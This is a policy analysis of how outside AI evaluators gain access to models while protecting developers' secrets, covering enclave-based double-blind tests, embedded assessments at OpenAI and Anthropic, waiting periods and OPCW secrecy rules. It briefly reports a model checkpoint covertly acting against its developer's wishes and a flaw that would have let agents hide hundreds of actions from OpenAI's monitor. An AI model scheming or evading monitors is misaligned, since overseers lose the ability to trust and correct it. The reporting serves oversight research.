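An evaluator who tests a closed model through the developer's interface reveals her questions to the developer, which could train on them, even by accident. The developer could give her the weights instead, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a test secret. Their report *Double Blind Evals*, from Google, the nonprofit OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others, describes a protocol meant to protect both sides.

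The protocol depends on a secure enclave, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. It uses this key to sign a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software it is running. Each party can check whether the hash matches the software it expects, and refuse to upload anything if it doesn't. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat this protection.

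The comparison only helps if both parties know what the software does, but each has code it wants to hide. The protocol lets them black out parts of their code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A developer can then hide how its model combines standard mathematical operations, and the evaluator still knows that the hidden code can't transmit her questions.

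The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers her questions and marking code. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it, but has no special privilege over it except the power to switch it off. Both check the signed hash. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy model or dummy test for the other to practise on. They then upload the real material, read the visible parts of each other's code and decide whether to approve it. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved, and it releases the result to whichever party they agreed should receive it.

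In the 2026 pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers. Singapore's institute ran a second evaluation with its own secret questions about content harmful in Singapore.

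Neither evaluation produced a public safety score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report of its findings, according to MINT Research. The pilot showed that two organisations can run a real commercial model against a real secret test. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and, according to MINT Research, five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes that trial as giving useful feedback on the security features still missing.

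Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of its design. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of Google's code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to reproduce its hash, because the build uses private signing keys, and Google's own service verified the signed hash. Because Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, AVERI relied heavily on the company from which it was hiding its questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies. Those testers would have the most reason to object to Google's role.

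The computing overhead looks small. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing earlier measurements by Nvidia, and found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck. The largest models won't fit on one chip, so the next step is to link many enclaves by encrypted connections.

The pilot did less to limit what departing staff could take with them than its name suggests. An inspector with ordinary black-box access wouldn't have had the weights either, and AVERI's staff still read the model's answers and remember them. The protocol would help more with white-box tests, because an enclave could run them on a model's internals without showing those internals to anyone, and could release only total scores. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in enclaves for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other.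 The post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes also putting an open-source language model in the enclave to do the checking. The human inspector would then know little beyond the verdict, but she would have to rely on the language model's judgement.

### What shallower access costs

Limiting what inspectors see also limits what they can find. Charnock and colleagues describe what inspectors lose at each level of access. Without white-box access, inspectors can't use the model's internal signals to search for hidden behaviour, inspect its internal representations for signs of lying, or test the safety filters separately from the model. Some of these methods have uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting missed. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had used them only on open models, so nobody knows how much they would add to inspections of closed ones.

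Without grey-box access, inspectors also can't use fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that are normally hidden and so gives a better estimate of the worst a model could do. Nor can they see the probabilities behind each answer. With these, an inspector can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. Without them, she needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing something the model does once in 1,000 attempts. But she might also work out the model's size from the same probabilities, so the developer can't easily allow one use and prevent the other.

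Black-box testing still finds many faults, but it is much weaker without the helpful-only version, the raw reasoning and the ability to switch off filters. Inspectors then can't tell from a refusal whether the model has a dangerous skill. Inspectors who get no access before release can only test the public product, so they find its dangers after people are already using it.

Different kinds of access don't fully replace one another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find through prompts, even for someone who has the entire training dataset. But they suggest that a developer worried about its secrets could offer deeper access to the model and fewer documents about it. That looks like a good trade when inspectors change jobs. An inspector who runs automated tests on a model's internals mostly takes away measurements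 of that one model, which probably lose their value sooner than training methods do.

Inspectors can't answer some questions without the more dangerous knowledge. Apollo Research argues that a model may begin to scheme (covertly pursue its own aims) partway through training and hide it by the end. MINT Research describes Apollo's tests on several checkpoints from one OpenAI training run. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint did what would score well, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. An inspector who sees only the final model can't detect that change, and finding its cause requires the training data and methods.

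Greco saw a similar danger at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He concluded that secrecy rules can become so strict that they undermine the confidence inspections are supposed to create. By 1991 the agency had seen few cases of alleged staff misconduct, none very significant, and people were calling on it to disclose more.

### What the inspector still remembers

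The measures protect the five classes of knowledge very unevenly:

| Measure | What it protects best | What the inspector can still remember |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Training methods outside the mandate | Everything inside it |
| Reading on site, with logs | Weights; bulky items such as code, transcripts and question sets | The gist of what she read or heard |
| Splitting work by topic | Training methods as a whole | How rivals compare on her topic |
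| Splitting work by developer | Comparisons of rivals' methods and test results | One developer's methods in full |
| Yes-or-no answers | Training methods; detailed test results | The answers |
| Double-blind test | Weights; inspection plans, but only from the developer | Test questions she wrote, answers she marked |

Limiting access gives the least protection to known weaknesses in safeguards, because a developer can't hide them from the inspector whose job is to find them. It can still withhold a training method that has no bearing on a test. The oversight body has the same difficulty with its own test plans, since someone has to write the tests. It can divide them among several people so that anyone who leaves knows only some of the questions.

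Training methods are easier to keep from inspectors, except where safety depends on them. If company A claims that its model is safe because of how it was trained, the inspector has to understand the training well enough to judge the claim, including what A tried before and why it failed. Locked reading rooms would keep her from taking the file on A's abandoned method to a new job at company B, but she could still tell a colleague there that the method doesn't work.

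## Terms AI developers have set for outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. By October both companies were negotiating with evaluators over how to protect what they would learn there.

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that the developers feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the people said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

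Having an observer present and banning simultaneous work for two companies would do little about an inspector who resigns. She will remember what was on a screen even if the observer stops her from photographing it. The ban would still let her finish at company A on a Friday and start at company B the next Monday.

The developers also wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential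 information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Control over publication protects a developer from a report that every competitor can read. But it doesn't stop someone who has left the evaluator to work for a competitor from privately telling a colleague there that the developer's method failed.

### A trial run in the summer

OpenAI had already tried some of these measures. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

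The two researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs, so what the researchers remember may still be useful to an attacker.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September. One of them gives the developer time to fix findings before publication, which also reduces the risk from staff who leave if the developer uses that time to make the fixes.

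### What the November pilot lets assessors see

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It had worked with Apollo Research and METR before. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of resources it may share, depending on the task: checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with its researchers.

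The four organisations have quite different jobs:

| Assessor | Task | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, approved researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
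| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by studying the model's internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's staff will probably leave with the knowledge most useful to a rival. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, compared with 18 person-days for the three reviewers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo's team will also see records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which could include failed attempts, the kind of thing the inspector in the earlier example remembered about A.

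Transluce's first engagement with OpenAI lasts only six weeks, but the two intend to start a second in early 2027, with broader access and a length of about eight weeks. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, so its staff will learn a lot about one part of OpenAI's work but perhaps little about the rest.

OpenAI also controls whom the assessors meet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team and choose which of its own staff they speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.)

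If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to others. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

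Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. A company's internal messages are one of the few places where an assessor might discover a problem that nobody had thought to mention. They also contain a great deal about projects unrelated to the assessment, and the assessor could remember any of it at their next job.

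### The cool-off clause

OpenAI's page lists six protocols for the pilot, one of them headed "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods", so OpenAI seems to have gone further than the ban on simultaneous work it was discussing in October. The clause has attracted little attention. In a critical article the day after the announcement, Mother Jones discussed access, approval of staff and control of the findings, but did not mention a waiting period.

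From the heading alone, "cool-off" could mean that an assessor must wait before joining a rival, or that someone who recently worked for OpenAI must wait before assessing it, which guards against bias. To protect OpenAI's secrets, the waiting period would have to come after the assessment, and its value would depend on its length, the people it binds, the employers it covers and the exceptions.

With the illustrative half-lives used earlier, knowledge would keep 59% of its value after a three-month wait if that value halves every 4 months, and 84% if it halves every 12. The starting date matters as much as the length. If the wait runs from the assessor's last access, someone who stays at Apollo for a year after the pilot may have no wait left when she resigns, which is reasonable because her knowledge is already a year old. If it runs from her resignation, she has to wait the full three months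 even though she has learned nothing new about OpenAI since the pilot.

A clause that binds only the six people on site would not cover colleagues at Apollo who read their drafts or supervise them. Extending it to everyone at Apollo would restrict people who know nothing confidential, and might make it harder for Apollo to recruit.

The list of employers should specify whether assessing a rival counts as working for that rival. Suppose every developer requires assessors to wait 12 months before assessing a competitor, and each assessment lasts four months. An assessor would need 36 months to examine three developers (three assessments and two gaps). Her knowledge of each developer would be at least a year old when she started on the next, but the oversight body might struggle to fill its teams because so few people are qualified.

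The clause should also cover a move to the developer that she assessed. OpenAI loses no secrets by hiring someone who assessed it, so it has little commercial reason to forbid the move. But an assessor who hopes for a job there may soften her report, and once hired she can tell OpenAI how her old employer plans its tests. The same problem can arise when a developer tries to buy a whole organisation. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

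Google DeepMind can afford to keep a researcher on full salary during a year-long wait, but a nonprofit evaluator may not be able to. If nobody pays people for the wait, those with the best offers from industry have the most reason to avoid embedded work. OpenAI may also have trouble enforcing the clause against an assessor personally if she lives in California, where courts don't enforce non-competes, though it could still refuse to admit her organisation again.

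### OpenAI's rule for suppliers

OpenAI applies a narrower rule to some other outsiders. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026), last updated in June, require a subcontractor to name everyone who will work on a project at least 15 days before it starts. Those people may not provide similar services to another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI approves in writing. The rule binds the named individuals, so a firm can serve two developers if it uses different people. The restriction ends when their work for OpenAI ends.

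When someone leaves, the subcontractor has one business day to cut off that person's access, and two hours to tell OpenAI if OpenAI or its customer manages the account. The subcontractor must keep security logs for at least a year, unless the contract or the law requires longer, and OpenAI may check its records for a year after the agreement ends. If a leak is discovered 18 months after the agreement ends, the logs may be gone and OpenAI's right to inspect will have expired. The subcontractor may still have the confidential data, because the default rule is to keep it for seven years before destroying it.

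OpenAI wrote these measures for companies that provide professional services. In them, "subcontractor" means the same as "supplier", and the contract excerpts for outside testers that OpenAI published in November 2025 also use "Supplier" for the tester. The shared term doesn't establish that the four organisations in the pilot work under the same rule.

The excerpts contain the duties of non-disclosure and non-use discussed earlier, and one adds a time limit. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for a trade secret, which stays confidential for as long as it remains one. A tester who learned something other than a trade secret 23 months before she resigned would therefore have to keep it confidential for one month after she left.

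Two years of confidentiality is more than enough for test results. If their value halves every four months, less than 2% of it would remain by then. A training method whose value halves every 12 months would keep a quarter of it, but the method would probably count as a trade secret and so stay protected. Two years could be too short for a technique that gets past a biological-weapons filter. A court might decide that the technique is not a trade secret because its value to an attacker is not the kind of commercial value required. The duty would then end after two years even if the technique still worked. An oversight body that borrows this clause should add a second exception to the time limit, for weaknesses that have not been fixed.

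It should also check who has signed. The excerpted terms bind the supplier, which will often be an organisation. An employee who leaves remains bound by whatever she signed with that organisation, but OpenAI may have no contract with her. The rules for subcontractors address this by requiring each assigned person to sign a confidentiality agreement or otherwise accept the duty in writing.

### What Anthropic has agreed

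Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, it said the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report its findings.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It said that with new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship.

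These terms cover publication, and Reuters reported no Anthropic rule about where an assessor may work afterwards. The distinction between old and new partners also offers little protection against leavers, because it depends on trust in the firm rather than in each employee. An evaluator that has worked with Anthropic for years can hire someone in March who moves to a rival in September.

### Job offers and the AEF-1 standard

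The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes an item on whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum's ties to industry, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the word "simultaneously" leaves out too much. He points out that an evaluator could answer "no" even if she left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly also ask about the recent past. *PNAS*, for instance, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

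Bak-Coleman's best example comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "no" for simultaneous employment. His point is that this answer was correct despite the talks. He also mentions a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not list the researcher's former job.

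Bak-Coleman says that people involved in the project contacted him after an earlier post and pointed him to AEF-1, which prompted this criticism. In the standard's defence, it has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and a careful evaluator would include a pending job offer. The source Bak-Coleman links for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section, so METR seems to have volunteered the information. But the standard will fail when evaluators are careless, and adding one more question to the checklist would take almost no effort.

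Bak-Coleman worries about biased findings, and most of his examples are people who had worked for the developer they later assessed. For protecting secrets, asking about job offers matters more than asking about past jobs. An inspector who is negotiating a job with developer B while reading developer A's documents has a reason to notice what B would want to know. If she reports the offer at once, the oversight body can move her to other work before she learns more. AEF-1 should therefore ask about talks with competitors as well as with the developer under assessment.

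Ownership can create a similar conflict for a whole organisation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid the arrangement. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investment doesn't by itself give Anthropic access to what Goodfire's staff learn.

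### Do the limits weaken scrutiny?

Developers argue that giving outsiders deep access requires limits of this kind. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the pilot gives assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Because OpenAI admits assessors voluntarily, a single leak could lead it to end access for all of them.

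Critics compare the pilot with what Altman promised. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the final version of the model. The November terms give Apollo less access than that. Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though he welcomes the pilot if it is a first step.

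Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the pilot's structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. All three were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

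According to Zvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for some form of improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right, employees who remember the firings may tell assessors less than the rules allow. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of leaving developers to police themselves. The researchers have a dispute with their former employer, but they also know from the inside how it handles such negotiations.

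Only some of the limits reduce what a departing assessor could take with her. If she can't read Slack or talk freely to staff, she will know less when she leaves, but she is also more likely to miss a fault. OpenAI could use its approval of team members to exclude someone who already has an offer from a rival, or someone whose last report it disliked. Redactions and formal confirmation restrict what she can publish, but she still remembers what she learned.

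A personal duty not to use confidential knowledge and a paid waiting period apply after an assessor has finished the assessment, so they needn't narrow what she can investigate. If developers mainly fear that assessors will join competitors, these two terms address that fear more directly than editorial control does. Neither gives full protection, which is a reason to keep assessors away from secrets irrelevant to their task, but a much weaker reason to control what they conclude.

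### When the inspected company writes the rule

A six-month waiting period could work differently in OpenAI's contract than in a regulator's rulebook, even with the same wording, because OpenAI can grant exceptions to the people who assess it. Its rule for suppliers lets a person work for a second AI lab if OpenAI approves in writing, and gives no criteria for the decision. An assessor who expects to need that approval has a reason not to annoy OpenAI. A public body can also grant exceptions unfairly, but the assessor isn't reporting on it.

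The assessor also depends on the developer for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their Hugging Face report and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

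Each developer also sets its own terms. OpenAI gave each of its four assessors different amounts of time and access, and Anthropic has separate terms. An inspector who has worked at three companies could have three waiting periods with different starting dates and three lists of forbidden employers. A public body could give her one rule that protected all three developers equally and also covered the body's own test plans, which developers have little reason to protect in their contracts.

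Outsiders may not be able to learn the contents of a private rule. Under the 2025 contract excerpts, the terms of the agreement are themselves confidential information, so a tester bound by them couldn't publish them without OpenAI's permission. The new pilot is more open, since Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Statutory waiting periods, by contrast, are public from the start, and anyone can object to them before they take effect.

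The developer has one advantage in writing such rules, because it knows which of its projects are sensitive and how soon it will publish them. It could reasonably ask for two months after one assessment and a year after another, where a regulator might impose six months on everybody. An oversight body can use that knowledge by having the developer propose a period for each assessment, with reasons, and then making the final decision itself.

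No government has yet taken on that role for embedded assessors in the United States. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how to conduct it. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. For now, evaluators have to negotiate those terms with each company they want to inspect.

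## The duty of secrecy after leaving an international inspectorate

Under OpenAI's contract excerpts, a tester must keep ordinary information confidential for two years after OpenAI discloses it. Governments wrote a much longer duty for chemical-weapons inspectors at the OPCW. That duty comes from a treaty, an agreement that each employee signs and the organisation's own rules, and these don't all last equally long.

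Suppose a chemist spends seven years inspecting plants for the OPCW, including two that make competing pesticides, and then joins a third manufacturer. She took no documents, but she remembers which reactor design one plant abandoned. Her position is much like that of the AI inspector who moves to company B.

### What the chemist agreed to

The confidentiality annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention bars OPCW inspectors and other staff from disclosing confidential information to unauthorised persons, "even after termination of their functions". It also bars them from telling any state, organisation or person outside the secretariat, including their own government, anything they learn through their work on a member state, even if it is not marked confidential. The annex mentions former staff only in the ban on disclosing confidential information, so it is less clear how far the broader ban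 still applies to them.

The annex also requires each employee to sign an individual secrecy agreement covering the period of employment and the five years after it. The OPCW uses a standard text, set out in its *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), instead of negotiating with each person. The agreement is between the employee and the secretariat, so a pesticide maker has no contract with an inspector who leaks its secret.

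While an inspector works for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), it has to remind her of the penalties for improper disclosure and consider her record on confidentiality when it evaluates her performance. Once she has left, a poor evaluation no longer matters to her, and the OPCW depends on the secrecy agreement she signed and on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Knowledge without documents

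A secrecy rule that covered only documents would miss the abandoned reactor design. The OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) avoids this by defining information as anything that can provide knowledge, "regardless of its physical or intangible character", including what an individual has perceived or retained. The policy notes that people can acquire information just by being on a site, and that even their clothes could become a source of it, presumably because clothes can pick up chemicals.

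The policy sorts confidential information into three levels, according to the damage its disclosure could do and the advantage it could give someone. Information is "restricted" if disclosing it would be prejudicial, "protected" if doing so would cause substantial damage, and "highly protected" if the damage would be serious. Unpublished information about a production process might be "protected", while the specific parameters of the process might be "highly protected". If an inspector sees something sensitive that is unrelated to chemical weapons, she has to treat it as "highly protected" unless the inspected state decides otherwise. The abandoned reactor design would probably fall under this rule.

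The OPCW also protects its own secrets in this way. Its examples of "protected" information include inspection planning, the goals of an inspection at a particular site and even travel arrangements. An AI inspectorate could classify its test questions by the same method.

Departing staff can follow the duty of secrecy more easily if they know what it covers. The OPCW's confidentiality policy requires it to record who has had access to each item of confidential information and when, and to keep a register of staff who regularly see confidential information about each state. An AI oversight body with similar records would have much of what it needs to list the information that someone who resigns must keep secret.

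Access to confidential information depends on what a person's work requires, and rank alone does not grant it. A chemist who leaves the inspectorate therefore loses her authorisation that day. If she has dinner with former colleagues a month later, they are not allowed to tell her what they found at the plant she used to inspect.

### Using a secret without passing it on

The treaty annex bans disclosure but doesn't mention use, so it may not stop the chemist from steering her new employer away from the reactor design without saying why.

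The OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* partly close this gap. Regulation 1.6 forbids staff to use non-public information "to private advantage" at any time. It also forbids them to publish anything based on that information without the director-general's written approval. The chemist would have trouble arguing that she gained no private advantage, because she earns a salary and perhaps a bonus for good advice.

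The phrase "private advantage" works less well for other leavers. An inspector who returns to her country's trade ministry and uses what she knows in a negotiation may gain nothing personally, and neither may one who joins a nonprofit. The *Policy on Confidentiality* does mention misuse that benefits or damages a third party. But it describes such misuse as something that can be "associated with" a breach, and its definition of a breach centres on unauthorised disclosure. A lawyer for the trade official could argue that using the knowledge without disclosing it was neither a breach nor to her private advantage.

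OpenAI's excerpted terms for outside testers are better worded because they let testers use the information only for the work they were hired to do. That rules out every other purpose, including a government's, without requiring proof of who benefited. An international AI inspectorate would need this broader rule more than OpenAI does, since many of its staff would return home to government jobs.

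The OPCW treats any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, regardless of intention or consequences. If a chemist who has left the inspectorate reveals a reactor design in a meeting, she commits a breach even if she meant no harm and her new employer never used the design, though the director-general would consider both facts in judging how serious it was.

### Year six

The chemist's secrecy agreement ends five years after she leaves, but the treaty's ban on disclosing confidential information has no end date, and neither does Regulation 1.6. She accepted the regulation when she took the job, because an OPCW employee's letter of appointment contains all the terms of employment, expressly or by reference.

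The information also stays classified. A state can set an expiry date for the classification when it provides the information; otherwise there is no time limit. The OPCW needs a state's written consent to declassify information which that state supplied, and even declassified information needs separate approval before it can be published.

The chemist therefore still has to keep quiet in year six, but the agreement she signed has expired, which could matter in court. In a serious case, the director-general can waive a former inspector's immunity, and the policy requires him to review her secrecy agreement for possible use in legal action. If she first disclosed the secret in year six, the expired agreement would probably be of little help. The court would have to decide whether an organisation's staff rules and a treaty between governments bind her personally.

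A more ordinary risk is that people remember the paper they signed better than the treaty behind it, so someone who remembers "five years" may believe she is free to talk after that. An agreement for AI inspectors should state on its first page that the permanent duties continue when the agreement ends. The inspectorate could also remind each leaver of this shortly before the five years are up.

Regulation 1.6 covers information that "has not been made public", so the chemist may discuss the reactor design under that rule once its owner has published it. If a hacker leaked it instead, the design would be public, but the OPCW's classification would still apply until someone changed it. She would have to ask whether anyone had, because she can no longer look up the classification herself.

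### Experts who were never employees

International inspectorates also rely on people who aren't on their staff. The OPCW's policy counts consultants and other contracted personnel as staff members for the duty of secrecy. Outside experts and laboratories that need confidential information must first accept a secrecy agreement that binds each person who will see it. An AI inspectorate that hired a firm such as Apollo Research could use this rule instead of relying on the firm's own employment contracts.

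The policy treats observers differently. A state that demands a challenge inspection may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and the observer may see confidential information. The sending state is fully responsible for ensuring that the observer is individually bound by the policy, and it must be able to impose penalties comparable to those for its own officials.

Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute seconded a tester to an international inspectorate for two years. Her managers in London would want to know what she had seen at an American or Chinese developer. The inspectorate's treaty could forbid her to tell them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and also make the British government answerable if she did. Without the second rule, the British government would have little reason to discourage a leak that benefited it.

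### Seven years and out

The chemist left the OPCW because her term of service had ended. The organisation describes itself as "non-career", and Staff Regulation 4.4 limits total service to seven years. OPCW (2003) traces the regulation to a decision by the member states in July 1999. A first contract normally lasts no more than three years, and under the regulation extensions become "progressively more difficult". Locally recruited support staff and linguists can stay longer if the organisation needs them.

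The limit on inspectors' length of service has caused enough trouble that member states have let the OPCW rehire former inspectors since 2014. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) renewed this permission because 21 team leaders were due to reach the limit in 2023. Their replacements had little experience, since there were few inspections during the pandemic. After a break, a former inspector can be rehired for up to three more years, but only if no other qualified candidate is available. Rehired inspectors may make up at most 20% of the total.

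Under OPCW (2023), the director-general can also extend contracts for up to 10 posts, one year at a time, to a maximum of 10 years' service. Member states planned to review this exception after three years. OPCW (2025) goes further by letting former staff apply for selected posts and serve another seven years. They can return only once and should normally have been away for at least three years. No more than 20 returning staff may work at the OPCW at any time. The Executive Council is to evaluate the change in 2027.

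An employee who served from 2018 to 2025, returned in 2028 and left in 2035 would have a secrecy agreement in force until 2040. The 2025 decision doesn't restrict where she works during the break, so she could work at a chemical company and then inspect its competitors. This would be a bigger problem in AI, where three years is long enough to join a developer and help build its next few models. An AI inspectorate that rehired people should ask where they worked during the break and keep them from inspecting their recent employer and its closest rivals.

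### How many former staff there would be

An inspectorate with 100 staff who all serve exactly seven years loses about 14 people a year (100/7). If their secrecy agreements last five years after they leave, about 71 former staff (5 × 100/7) are bound by them at any time. Early resignations raise the number. If the average stay were four years, 25 people would leave each year and 125 former staff would be bound, more than the inspectorate employs.

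The number of former staff whose agreements have expired keeps growing. After 21 years of steady turnover, 300 people would have left, and about 229 of them would be bound only by the permanent duties. An inspectorate could keep 300 addresses current and send an annual letter, so the administrative work isn't a strong reason to end the agreements after five years.

In a career service whose inspectors stay 20 years on average, 5 would leave each year and 25 would have left within the five-year period. The seven-year limit therefore nearly triples the number of former staff to worry about. Each of them probably doesn't know many fewer commercial secrets than someone with 20 years' service.

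The half-life method used earlier explains why. Suppose an inspector learns secrets at a steady rate and their value halves every 12 months, the longer of the two illustrative half-lives. If she leaves after *T* years, the secrets she takes with her are worth as much as (1 − 0.5^*T*)/ln 2 years' worth of fresh secrets.

| Years of service | Value at departure, in years' worth of fresh secrets |
|---|---|
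| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.44 |

An inspector's old secrets lose their value about as fast as she learns new ones, so the inspector who leaves after 20 years takes away less than 1% more commercial knowledge than the one who leaves after seven. An inspector who leaves after two years takes away about three-quarters as much. A tenure limit therefore does almost nothing to reduce the commercial knowledge each person takes away, unless it is so short that she barely learns the job. The calculation leaves out knowledge that keeps its value, such as knowledge of unrepaired weaknesses and of the inspectorate's own habits, and a long-serving inspector would know more about both.

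One advantage of a fixed term for secrecy is that the inspectorate knows years ahead when each person must leave. In the same example, about half the value of the secrets a seven-year inspector leaves with comes from her final year. If she spent that year training new inspectors or writing guidance, without access to new secrets, she would leave with about half as much. But one-seventh of the staff would be in their final year at any time, so an inspectorate of 100 would have only about 86 people available for sensitive inspections. A final six months without access would reduce the value by about 30% and leave roughly 93 people available.

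An AI inspectorate might want to limit how long staff can serve, for instance to give more countries a turn at the senior posts. But a limit forces people out in mid-career, when an AI developer may be the employer most interested in hiring them. If the main aim is to reduce leaks by former staff, longer contracts and enough pay to keep people seem better.

### The nuclear inspectors' rules

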